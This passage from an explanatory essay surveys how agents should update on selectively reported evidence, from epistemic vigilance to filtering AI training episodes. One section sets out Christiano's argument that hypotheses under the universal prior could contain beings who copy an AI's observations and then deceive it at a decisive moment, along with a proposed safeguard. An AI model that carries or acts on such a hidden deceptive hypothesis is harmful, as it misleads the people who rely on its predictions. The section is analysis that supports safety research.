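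A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the model from the simple rule by having adviser and listener gain together, for example by splitting the referral bonus. In this case the model predicts that a larger bonus will increase trust, while the simple rule predicts that it will reduce trust. Trust increased. The model's correlations were again about 0.96, and the simple rule's were negative. The researchers first explained to participants that the rewards went together, and excluded 83 people who didn't understand this. The results could also come from people switching between two simple rules depending on the situation. Participants did allow for motives that had been explained to them, whereas receivers in the disclosure experiments had to work out for themselves what silence meant.

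Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, model listeners who hear only selected truths. For example, a drug company's investigator might report that some patients improved and omit that most did not. The paper compares a credulous listener, who assumes that the speaker wants to inform, with a vigilant one, who allows for bias. The credulous listener learns quickly from a cooperative speaker but is easy to persuade. The vigilant listener takes longer but recovers the truth more accurately, even from a speaker who only wants to persuade.

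For example, suppose five patients take a drug, and any number from 0 to 5 is equally likely to have improved. The investigator can say "at least one improved" or "most did not improve". An informative investigator picks the true statement that rules out more possibilities, and so says "at least one improved" only if three or more did. An investigator who wants the drug to look good says it whenever it is true. A credulous listener mistakes this second investigator for the first and expects 4 improvements on average, while a vigilant listener expects 3. The naive update, which considers only that the statement is true, also gives 3, because this investigator is equally likely to make the statement in every case where it is true. The vigilant listener learns more slowly than the credulous one because the statement rules out only the possibility that nobody improved.

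### A source that knows the agent's rule

In the examples so far, the agent could work out the procedure and then update. But a source that knows how the agent updates can choose its procedure accordingly, so the agent has no fixed report probabilities to update from. For example, the clever arguer has a reason to keep talking if he knows that the listener will lower her belief when he stops. Participants in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay noted that if the listener treats feeble arguments for one box as evidence for the other, the other box's owner can pay someone to argue feebly for the first. A listener who doesn't know who is paying therefore can't safely treat weak arguments for a box as evidence against it.

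*Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how language models handle persuasion, cites a follow-up study led by Fang, which found that people are not vigilant about speakers who exploit the inferences listeners draw from word choice. Learning a source's habits from experience may not solve this problem. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) models a listener who gradually works out which of a speaker's claims are reliable by observing what the speaker says, but a strategic speaker can shape what such a listener learns.

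One way to deal with this is to look for an equilibrium, in which the source's procedure is the best one for it given the agent's rule, and the agent's rule is correct given that procedure. The unraveling argument takes this approach, but it assumes that each side can work out what the other will do. An agent that doubts that assumption can ignore the source, plan for the worst case, or commit to a rule in advance. We can compare these approaches in the prosecutor's case, assuming that he knows the judge's rule and responds as well as he can.

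| Judge's rule | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a guilty result at face value | 100 | 30 |
| Ignores the prosecutor | 0 | 70 |
| Makes the full update and convicts at 0.5 or above | 60 | 70 |
| Makes the full update but commits to convicting only at 0.9 or above | 33 | 97 |

The judge loses nothing by ignoring the prosecutor here, because his investigation was of no benefit to her. A buyer would lose by ignoring a seller who can prove high quality. Milgrom points out that if the buyer ignores every report, the seller has no reason to say anything useful, so neither has a reason to change. He considers this outcome unreasonable because a buyer who saw a precise and relevant proof would not ignore it.

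Planning for the worst case, as in minimax updating, can lead to the same behaviour. If the judge sees the investigation's result but not its design, the worst possibility is that the investigation always points to guilt. Convicting would then be right in 30 cases out of 100 and acquitting in 70, so she acquits everyone. When the source can prove what it says, the worst-case rule becomes Milgrom's extreme skepticism. This works well if every seller has proof but is too harsh if some don't. In the earlier example, it gives high quality a probability of 0 after silence, when the correct figure was 1/6.

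An agent can do better by committing to a decision rule in advance, because the rule changes what the source reveals. If the judge announces that she will convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and only about 3 of the 70 innocent ones. But she has to be able to keep to her rule. When a result puts the probability of guilt at 0.6, convicting serves her goals better than acquitting, and a prosecutor who expects her to give in will run a weaker investigation. If no available investigation can raise the probability to 0.9, the rule leads her to acquit everyone, even when convicting some defendants would be right more often than not.

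*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a responder who must approve or reject policies and sometimes can't evaluate them herself. She gains from committing to an approval rule in advance whenever she would otherwise approve unfamiliar policies only some of the time. When there are many policies to pick from, her payoff without commitment is close to zero, and committing can help her a lot. But Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry showed in 2017 that, in a broad class of problems where a source can hide evidence but not fake it, a receiver who commits in advance does no better than one who waits to see the evidence. Their result assumes that sources tell the whole truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding it.

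### An agent who chooses every observation

The sources above control only some of what the agent sees. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, considered agents who might choose all of it. His essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* concerns a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of observations, and a program L bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−L. This *universal prior* gives some weight to every pattern a computer can produce. The predictor then conditions on what it has seen.

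Christiano's argument runs as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these.
2. To predict the data from a particular camera, a program needs the laws of a universe and instructions for where in that universe to read the data.
3. Beings who understand this could write data of their own in a place that a short program would read.
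4. They could copy the observations of people elsewhere who use the universal prior for important decisions, and then change the data at a moment when a wrong prediction would benefit them.

The straightforward program needs bits to pick out one camera from everything else in our universe. In the rival program, the beings choose which observer to copy, so the program might be shorter. If it were 20 bits shorter, it would have about a million times the weight. Both programs predict the past observations perfectly, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 until the data change. The beings are a source that knows the agent's rule and has designed its whole procedure around it.

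The length comparison is open to question, because nobody has calculated the lengths and a different programming language could reverse the result. The beings would also have to want this influence, guess which language matters and outdo competitors with other aims, all of which reduces the weight of any particular deception. The argument shows that a rival program of this kind could be shorter, but it gives little reason to be confident that one is.

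Another reply is that no real predictor can simulate entire universes. Christiano set computational limits aside from the start, but a prior that also penalises slow programs would give these hypotheses much less weight. Such a prior might not remove the problem entirely, since a program could contain an agent that reasons about our world without simulating it in full detail.

The damage to the agent's predictions is also limited. If the straightforward program is L bits long and always right, the universal prior gives the true observations a total probability of at least 2^−L, so its total logarithmic loss, measured in bits, can't exceed L, however long the sequence. The agent rejects a program as soon as it sees that the program made a false prediction. But beings who could choose when to deceive would wait for a decision where one error was enough. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel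 Nanda proposed a safeguard in 2021 for a program that learns by imitating a person. The program asks the person what to do when its leading hypotheses disagree, so a deceptive hypothesis can't determine the action by itself while a correct one also has substantial weight.

One can also accept the conclusion. If the universal prior expresses an agent's beliefs, and the length comparison favours the beings, the agent should think that someone may be choosing its observations. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to reject the universal prior as a description of their own beliefs.

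## Limits of conditioning on the fact of observation

The standard advice for handling selected evidence is to condition on having received the report, not only on its content. To do this, an agent must know which report it received and have a probability of receiving it in each possible world. An agent with imperfect senses may be unsure which report it received, and one with limited computing power may be unable to calculate the probabilities.

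### An honest speaker who lists theorems

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that the full update can be impossible to compute even if the speaker is honest and easy to predict. A listener hears a speaker make one statement after another. Demski considers four properties that the listener might have:

- **Rich hypotheses.** For any list of statements that a computer program could print, the listener gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
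- **Trust.** The speaker may leave things out but never says anything false, so the probability of X given that the speaker claims X is 1.
- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program could work out the listener's probability for any statement.

Demski argues that no Bayesian listener can have all four. He labels this a theorem or conjecture and only sketches a proof.

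Suppose the speaker lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can print all of these theorems, one after another, by checking every possible proof. The listener's hypotheses therefore include the hypothesis H that the speaker is reading out exactly this list. Suppose H starts with a probability of 1/1000. It predicts every remark correctly, while hypotheses that predict other lists lose probability as their predictions fail. After finitely many remarks, the listener is more than 50% confident that the speaker will follow this list forever.

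For any theorem T, even one the speaker won't reach for a billion years, the listener is more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually state it. Because the speaker is honest, T is true if the speaker states it, so T must have a probability above 1/2. If the negation of a statement is a theorem, the negation has a probability above 1/2, so the statement has a probability below 1/2.

No program can compute probabilities like these. If one could, we could write a program Q that computes the listener's probability for the statement "Q prints 1", then prints 0 if this probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If Q prints 0, we can disprove the statement in Peano arithmetic by following Q's steps, so its probability should have been below 1/2 and Q should have printed 1. If Q prints 1, we can prove the statement the same way, so its probability should have been above 1/2 and Q should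 have printed 0.

Trusting each claim slightly less doesn't help. If the listener gives each claim a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, the probability of T still ends up above 1/2 once the listener is more than 51% confident in the list.

A commenter asked why the listener couldn't be confident in H and still be wrong about which statements are theorems, for example by giving only a 1% chance to the speaker ever stating T. Demski replied that a Bayesian hypothesis implies all its consequences immediately. If H implies that the speaker will state T, then the speaker stating T must be at least as probable as H.

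The commenter then objected that the trouble comes from requiring the listener to already believe everything the speaker will ever say, and that the argument had little to do with honesty or filtered evidence. Another participant answered that the listener could meet this requirement or trust the speaker, but not both.

The objection is partly right. A listener who assigns a probability to "the speaker will state T at some time" has the problem whether or not the speaker is honest. The listener could avoid it by predicting only what the speaker will say at each particular time, which a program can do. But this doesn't work for a listener who trusts the speaker, because trust ties the probability of T to every time at which the speaker might state it. Demski agreed that, as research, the result is better described as a limit on what certain priors over mathematical statements can learn.

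MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents a similar, earlier result, proved by Will Sawin and Demski, about agents that become certain of a true general law, such as "every number has property F", after seeing enough instances. If such an agent's probabilities are computable and meet some plausible conditions, the agent will come to disbelieve some true statements of a more complex form, such as "for every number there is another that stands in relation R to it".

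Neither result shows how badly an ordinary listener would do, and Demski's essay gave no practical example of failure. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* gives one, where two camps of news sources each select what they report. Anyone persuaded by one camp will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's, so the listener has to judge the sources and the facts together. A commenter on the partisan news essay asked for a mathematical statement and a proof, and pointed out that readers can often check court rulings, laws and scientific papers for themselves. The example makes it plausible that the problem is serious in practice, but doesn't prove that rational analysis is impossible.

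### Learning without a separate observation

Demski suggested that *logical inductors* can handle reports without separating a fact from its observation. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Roughly, an algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly can earn unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

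The algorithm receives a stream of proved statements. When T arrives, its price goes to 1, and the algorithm doesn't need another statement saying "I was shown T". If the order of arrival follows a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can profit from it. Suppose the same method set prices for boxes that might contain diamonds, and a clever arguer always mentioned the favourable signs first. If the price of "diamond" rose too far after each sign, a trader could sell then and profit when someone opened the box. Over many boxes, the prices would have to adjust until this strategy stopped making money, even though nobody had modelled the arguer.

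Demski's argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because a logical inductor doesn't have to believe all the consequences of a hypothesis at once. It can give a distant theorem a probability of 0.3 even while it expects the speaker to keep listing theorems. Its beliefs become fully consistent only in the limit.

The guarantee concerns the long run, so it is of little use to a contestant who plays the Monty Hall game once and can get the right answer immediately by writing out a table of worlds and reports. *Logical Induction (incomplete)* notes that the algorithm also needs immense computing resources.

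The algorithm also depends on its inputs. *Logical Induction (incomplete)* describes it as taking input from a theorem prover, which must eventually prove everything that can be proved. A source that hides facts forever doesn't meet this condition. If nobody ever opens the boxes, a trader who distrusts the arguer never gets paid, and nothing pushes the prices to change.

### Observing that one observed

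In Monty Hall, a contestant making the full update conditions on the host having opened door 3. But she learned this by noticing it. Should she also condition on having noticed it, and then on having noticed that she noticed?

If the contestant always notices what the host does, the extra steps don't change the likelihood ratio, because the probability of noticing is 1 in every world. An extra step matters only if its probability varies between worlds. Suppose she looks away and relies on an automatic camera. When the car is behind door 1, the host pauses to choose, and the camera always catches him. When it is behind door 2, he moves quickly, and the camera catches him half the time. A picture of him opening door 3 then has probability 1/2 × 1 if the car is behind door 1 and 1 × 1/2 if it is behind door 2. These are equal, so given such a picture, staying wins with probability 1/2 instead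 of 1/3. To get this answer, she has to count the camera as part of the reporting procedure.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives a general argument that one step is enough. An agent learns P, in this sense, when P is the strongest proposition it takes in from outside. Schoenfield proves that the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to condition on having learned P, the rule Hutchison had proposed for other reasons. An agent that follows this rule becomes certain that it learned P. That certainty comes from processing the input and is not a new input, so it doesn't call for another step.

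This ends the regress but leaves open what counts as the input. Schoenfield notes that if someone thinks the contestant's input is "I gained the information that there is a goat", then under the rule the contestant should condition on having learned that.

The rule is also harder for a limited agent to follow. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman objects that an agent may learn P without being able to realise that it did, and proposes comparing only the plans that the agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that this proposal has odd results if agents misjudge their abilities. A parent might reasonably but wrongly believe that they will always be certain their child is the best player on the team. If they thought that was the only plan they could carry out, the proposal would require them to stay certain even after seeing that the child was mediocre. Schoenfield adds that the rule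 describes ideal information processing, and that attaching "I learned that" to an input is as simple an operation as any other. This defends the rule as an ideal but doesn't help an agent that can't perform the operation.

Schwarz, in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, also contrasts ideal agents, which are always certain what their evidence is, with real ones, whose perception filters and compresses what comes in. Schwarz looks at a building and sees that it has four floors, that a pipe divides it into matching halves, and that the left half has three windows at ground level. The windows form a grid, so there must be 24, but Schwarz doesn't see that there are 24. An agent like this can't condition on everything in its visual field, because most of it never becomes a belief.

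### Overlapping evidence and biased inquiry

In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that conditioning on what one learns maximises expected accuracy. Schoenfield points out that the proof requires an agent to be certain that it will learn P whenever P is true, and that P is true whenever it learns P. Ordinary learning often fails the first condition. Someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but they might also hear only static even if it is raining there.

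*Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) uses a version of Monty Hall with three cups. A ball is equally likely to be under cup 1, 2 or 3. Bonnie, who knows where it is, lifts cup 1 or cup 3 to show that it is empty. We can suppose that she tosses a coin to decide which to lift if the ball is under cup 2. The agent therefore learns "not 1" or "not 3", and both are true if the ball is under cup 2.

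As with the contestant's door, an agent that plans to condition on the content will give cup 2 a probability of 1/2, while an agent that plans to condition on what it learned will give it 1/3. The first plan has an expected Brier loss of 0.50, and the second has 0.44.

The second plan requires the agent to know which of the two things it learned. *Externalists* about evidence hold that an agent can have evidence without being able to tell that it does. In their standard example, someone who sees a red wall in good light has conclusive evidence that the wall is red. Someone who sees a white wall under a red lamp lacks this evidence but can't tell that they lack it.

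*The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (Salow) argues that if externalism about evidence were true, agents could bias their own inquiries. Suppose someone wants to believe that they are popular, and asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if they are popular and to shine a red light on it if they aren't. On the externalist account, looking at the wall gives them conclusive evidence of popularity in the first case and no evidence in the second. If they start with confidence 1/2 that they are popular and follow their evidence, their confidence will either rise to 1 or stay at 1/2, so before looking they expect it to be 3/4 on average. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that an agent's evidence must always include what its evidence is.

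An externalist could reply that arranging the trick lighting changes what the person can learn by looking. Salow answers that the problem already arises in an ordinary case. Looking at a wall could give someone conclusive evidence that it has the colour it seems to have, but could never give them evidence that it doesn't.

Gallow shows how a friend could use a game with three cups to keep raising a person's confidence that they are popular. The friend puts a ball under cup 2 if the person is popular and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3, then lifts an empty cup other than cup 2. If the person starts at 1/3 and conditions only on the content of the observation, that this cup is empty, their confidence rises to 1/2 whichever cup the friend lifts. Three more rounds raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9.

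Salow blames externalism for results like this, while Gallow blames the rule of conditioning on content. An *internalist*, who holds that people can always tell what their evidence is, can add that a person who learns "not 1" also notices how their beliefs have changed. From that change they can tell which of the two things they learned, so the possible inputs no longer overlap. Gallow's diagnosis seems more useful for designing an agent, because a designer can change the update rule but may be unable to give the agent perfect knowledge of its own inputs.

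### Planning for mistakes

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, distinguish following a rule from planning to follow it. The most accurate rule is to be certain of every truth, but an agent that planned to follow it would have to guess the truth and would often be certain of something false. They therefore judge a plan by the beliefs it would produce, including those produced by mistake.

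Suppose the agent sees Bonnie from a distance and mistakes cup 1 for cup 3, or cup 3 for cup 1, one time in five. In 30 games, the ball is under each cup 10 times. The agent takes the lifted cup to be cup 3 in 8 of the games with the ball under cup 1, 5 with it under cup 2, and 2 with it under cup 3. Its best plan is to give cups 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 8/15, 5/15 and 2/15 when it takes the lifted cup to be cup 3.

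| Plan for when cup 3 is lifted | Probabilities of cups 1, 2 and 3 | Expected loss if the agent never misreads | Expected loss if it misreads one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on "not 3" | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Condition on having learned "not 3" | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Allow for misreading | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

A defender of the standard advice can say that the third plan is an ordinary full update on the report "the lifted cup looked like cup 3". This is correct if the agent can tell how things looked to it. Isaacs and Russell reply that the agent doesn't need any belief about how things looked. The "guess" in their model is only a way to calculate how the agent's beliefs are likely to depend on the world.

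Another example is an unmarked clock whose single hand is equally likely to be in any of twelve positions. The agent's guess at the position is equally likely to be the true one or either of its neighbours. If the hand is at 2, the agent's evidence is that it is at 1, 2 or 3. No other position gives exactly this evidence, so under Schoenfield's rule the agent should be certain that the hand is at 2. An agent that planned to follow this rule would be certain of a wrong position two thirds of the time, for an expected loss of 1.33. Not looking would be better, with an expected loss of 0.92.

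The agent can't solve this by choosing only plans it is sure to carry out. Such a plan would have to prescribe the same beliefs for neighbouring positions, and therefore for all twelve, so the agent would never learn anything. The best plan is to spread its belief equally over the true position and its two neighbours. The agent will often centre this range on the wrong position, but the range will always include the right one, and the expected loss is 0.67. Here the best plan happens to be ordinary conditioning on the three positions, because the agent is equally likely to make the same guess from each of them.

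In another case, the agent is waiting for an old friend, and the next person to come in is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. The agent always recognises the friend but mistakes a stranger for the friend half the time. An externalist might plan to be certain it is the friend when it is, and to keep the probability of the friend at 1/2 when it is a stranger. Counting the mistakes, this plan has an expected loss of 0.63, which is worse than the 0.50 from ignoring the person's face. The best plan has an expected loss of 0.33. It gives the friend a probability of 2/3 when it is the friend and is certain of a stranger when it is a stranger.

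The plan also avoids Salow's problem. The agent ends up at 2/3 in three quarters of cases and at 0 in the rest, so its average probability is 1/2, the same as before. Under the externalist plan, the average would be 0.875. Salow answers this example differently, arguing that someone who knows they would recognise their friend can infer that a person who merely looks familiar is a stranger. Isaacs and Russell's agent can't make this inference, because it is no better at identifying its own feelings than at identifying people.

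Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, accepts much of this but questions which plans the comparison includes. The model applies every plan to the same guess, though most ways of updating don't seem to involve guessing which world is actual. Schwarz also objects to treating faulty reasoning like a faulty sensor. Isaacs and Russell discuss a person whose credence in a claim can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. If the evidence supports the claim to degree 0.9, a credence of 1 has a lower expected Brier loss than 1/2 (0.2 against 0.5), but its expected logarithmic loss is infinite. Schwarz would say that all three options are wrong and that the person's credence ought to be 0.9, whereas having a poor thermometer is not irrational.

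Isaacs and Russell acknowledge that their simple model assumes an agent's mistakes don't depend on its plan. This may often be false, since an agent could make more errors with a complicated plan than with a simple one. In the cups example, allowing for misreading reduces the expected loss by only about 0.04 compared with conditioning on having learned "not 3", so a small increase in errors could cancel the benefit.

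## Learning from selected training data and repeated episodes

Training an AI system usually amounts to a naive update, because the training procedure adjusts the system until it predicts its examples well, without accounting for how they came to be in the training data. Developers often take these examples from earlier *episodes*, each of which is one bounded run of an AI system, from its first input to its last action. What a system should learn from these episodes depends on which ones the developers kept, who chose the actions, what the system knows about the source, and how often the same observation occurs.

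### Which episodes the developers kept

Suppose a team tries two ways of doing a task, 100 times each. The safe method works 60 times and the risky one 20 times. The team then deletes every failure. Both methods now have a 100% success rate in the remaining log, regardless of their true success rates.

The number of entries still carries some information. The log holds 60 safe episodes and 20 risky ones, so a system that imitates it uses the safe method three times in four and succeeds in 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50% of its attempts. That is higher than the team's 40% but lower than the 60% the system would get by always using the safe method. The result depends on how often the team tried each method. After 100 safe attempts and 900 risky ones, the log would hold 60 safe episodes and 180 risky ones, and a system that imitated it would succeed 30% of the time.

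*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the general case, in which a model trained only on episodes with positive reward learns to match the original mix of episodes, weighted by reward. A method's share of the log therefore reflects both how often someone tried it and how often it worked.

The same distortion can arise when nobody deletes any data. Some systems, such as the Decision Transformer, learn to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward that the episode went on to earn. An operator then asks for a high reward, and the system takes the action it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails when luck affects the reward. In its smallest example, three actions appear equally often in the training data. One always earns 1. Another earns 1 half of the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5.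 The third never earns 1. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds therefore took the sure action and one third took the gamble. However much data of this kind it trains on, a system asked for a reward of 1 will gamble a third of the time and average 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

Paster and colleagues prove that a system of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if selecting the episodes that reached it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Selecting the episodes that earned 1 changes those probabilities, because the gamble always wins in them, but selecting the episodes in which the agent took the sure action does not. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the environment's next step, then labels each episode with its group's average reward. On the gambling task, ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0, compared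 with −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. It also did better at Connect Four (0.99 against 0.80) and the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57).

### Weighting episodes by their chance of selection

If the log includes some failures, an analyst can undo the selection with *inverse probability weighting*, which counts each logged episode as 1 divided by the probability that the team would keep it. If the team keeps every success and a random tenth of the failures, each success counts as 1 and each logged failure counts as 10.

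| | Safe method | Risky method |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the log | 60 | 20 |
| Failures in the log | 4 | 8 |
| Success rate at face value | 94% | 71% |
| Failures after weighting by 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Success rate after weighting | 60% | 20% |

This works because the team knows its own rule. In *Beyond survivorship bias*, Dunn and Beltran (2026) list three conditions for an analyst who has to estimate the selection probabilities instead. The analyst must have measured enough of the variables that influenced selection. Among cases alike in those variables, selection must not depend on the outcome. Every kind of case must also have had some chance of selection, a condition called *positivity*.

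If the team never keeps a failure, positivity does not hold, and the weight for a failure would be 1 divided by 0. A log with 60 successes fits 60 attempts just as well as 6,000. The team could recover the success rates by recording the number of attempts, but it still would not know what the failures looked like.

Dunn and Beltran discuss drug discovery, where chemists discard some compounds on safety grounds before anyone tests them. Programs that generate new molecules now propose compounds similar to the discarded ones, and developers evaluate them with a safety model trained only on the compounds that chemists kept. The model's errors on these new compounds may not lower its measured accuracy, because the test data also leave out the discarded compounds. A compound's exclusion does not prove that it was toxic, since chemists also drop compounds that are weak, hard to make or unprofitable.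 Reweighting the old records cannot show whether the excluded compounds were toxic, so the developers need new tests or further assumptions.

Weighting can also fail when the chance of selection is very small rather than zero. If the team keeps one failure in 1,000, there is a 96% chance that none of the safe method's 40 failures reaches the log, and the method then appears never to fail. If one failure is logged, it counts as 1,000, and the estimated success rate is 60/1,060, or 6%. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on choosing a different quantity to estimate when positivity fails. The team might, for instance, limit its conclusions to the kinds of task for which it kept a reasonable share of the failures.

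### What happens when developers filter reasoning and agent records

Language model developers commonly generate many worked solutions and train only on those that reach the right answer. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the solutions this discards. They had one model write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, sorted the results by whether the final answer was right, and trained five other models on equal numbers of each kind. The table shows average scores for one of the five, Qwen2.5-7B.

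| Training data | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Right answers only | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Wrong answers only | 53.5 | 66.2 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 |

All five models scored 10 to 15 points higher on general reasoning after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the wrong solutions, many of which contain sound steps. Another reason may be that the answers were not reliably sorted into right and wrong. A model they used to classify the errors in 3,660 of the wrong mathematics solutions put 2,599 under "evaluation system", which may mean that the grading was at fault.

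*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found a similar pattern with 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems. Models trained on the wrong solutions gained almost as much as models trained on the right ones. Filtering also made little difference to the web-browsing agents in *TimeWarp* (2026). One model completed 38.5% of tasks after training on filtered records and 38.1% after training on unfiltered ones.

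How training records are filtered can matter more than whether they are filtered at all. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained agents to do part of the training of other models. An agent whose training records were filtered only by outcome completed a successful training run in 10 of 12 settings. Filtering by behaviour, with or without the outcome filter, raised this to 12 of 12. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also judges records by how the agent worked, because a successful agent may have found a leaked answer and a failed one may have diagnosed its errors well. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that keeping only successful episodes can remove those that would teach a system to recover from errors.

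These experiments measured how well the models performed, not how often they expected to succeed, so they don't test for the distortion in the two-method example. Most also involved solutions that depend more on reasoning than on luck. A model can learn nine sound steps from a solution that ends in a wrong answer, whereas a lucky gamble misleads it about the odds.

*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) warns that agents which store only their successes will overestimate their chances, and recommends complete logs. But complete logs may not be enough, because a system can have failures in its record and still make little use of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers offered models nine contracts in a row and kept the earlier ones in view, along with the outcomes of those the model had accepted. They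 chose tasks that the model had a 1/2 probability of completing. As results came in, GPT 4.1's average predicted success rate hardly changed and Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat, but both models remained highly overconfident. Newer models may do better.

### Who chose the actions

Records often show the actions of people or systems that knew more than the learner does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how imitating such an expert can lead a model to treat its own guesses as evidence.

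In one example, a prize is in one of two boxes and a frog is in the other. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices and results, but the records don't include what the expert was told. The model predicts the expert's episodes correctly. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 of holding the prize, and once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize.

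Now the model chooses a box by sampling an action from its own predictions, so it picks each box half of the time. Suppose it picks box 1. In every record where someone opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still 1/2.

The error is to treat the model's own choice as if the expert had made it. The expert opened box 1 with probability 1 if the prize was there and 0 otherwise, so the expert's choice revealed where the prize was. The model's own choice has probability 1/2 wherever the prize is, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is no evidence of the prize's location.

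Ortega and colleagues repair the update by treating the model's actions as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causation for setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. If someone else chose the action knowing θ, the update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the middle factor is the same for every θ and drops out:

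P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks the action a as an intervention, so the model still updates on the action's results but not on the fact that it chose the action.

A second example shows how the error builds up over time. A gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each arm a probability of 1/5 of being the best, then happens to pull arm 3, which doesn't pay. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull is six times as probable if arm 3 is the best as it is if another arm is. The failure to pay is a third as probable, so the combined likelihood ratio is 6 × 1/3 = 2, and the model becomes more confident that arm 3 is the best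 even though it lost.

| Result of pulling arm 3 | Probability that arm 3 is best, treating the pull as the expert's | Probability, treating the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Doesn't pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 rounds each. In one run of the faulty version, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. In another run it settled mostly on arm 2, and in the third it found the best arm, arm 1. With interventions, the model tried more arms at first, then pulled arm 1 in 14 of the 15 rounds that made up the last five of each run. These six short runs illustrate the argument, but they are too few to estimate how large the effect is in general.

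Text generation raises the same problem, because each word a language model produces becomes part of its input for the next. Suppose a customer asks a restaurant's chatbot what is on the menu, and it guesses cheeseburgers. In human writing, a confident statement about a menu usually comes from someone who has seen it. If the chatbot reads its own guess the same way, it will take the guess as evidence that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, and may return to it even after the customer corrects it. If developers add generated text to later training data, new models will learn from the same guesses as if they were reports.

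Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train a model to make this distinction. During training, the model picks a box itself and the episode continues from that choice. The expert then reveals which box an informed person would have opened, and training adjusts the model toward that answer. The model also learns to predict what it will find in the box it opened. Since its own picks match the prize only half the time, it learns that they don't predict the prize.

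This method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because if the model picks a different box from the expert, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Joining it to another record that starts with the model's choice doesn't work either, since the prize may have been in a different box in that record. Ortega and colleagues left this case open. Recorded demonstrations cause no trouble if the observations already reveal what the expert knew, for example if the boxes are transparent. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the error in another way, by treating the agent's action as an input from outside the model of the environment.

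The repair works only if the agent's earlier choice relied on nothing missing from its present record. An agent that read a file, chose box 1, and later lost the file from its memory should treat its choice as evidence. The general rule is still the full update, in which the agent considers how probable its action was in each world, given what it knew when it acted.

Ortega and colleagues noted that asking a model for actions that lead to a chosen goal fails for a similar reason, and Paster and colleagues demonstrated such failures in experiments a year later. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that agents with more of their own failed actions in their input were less successful afterwards, across three sets of tasks. This might happen because the agent takes its errors as a sign that it is continuing the record of someone unskilled. But harder tasks also produce more errors, and failed steps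 fill the input with distracting text. The researchers then trained agents to take fewer invalid actions, which raised one model's success rate from 55.1% to 58.4% on one set of tasks and from 31.2% to 41.2% on another. This shows that avoiding the errors helps, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What the learner knows about the source

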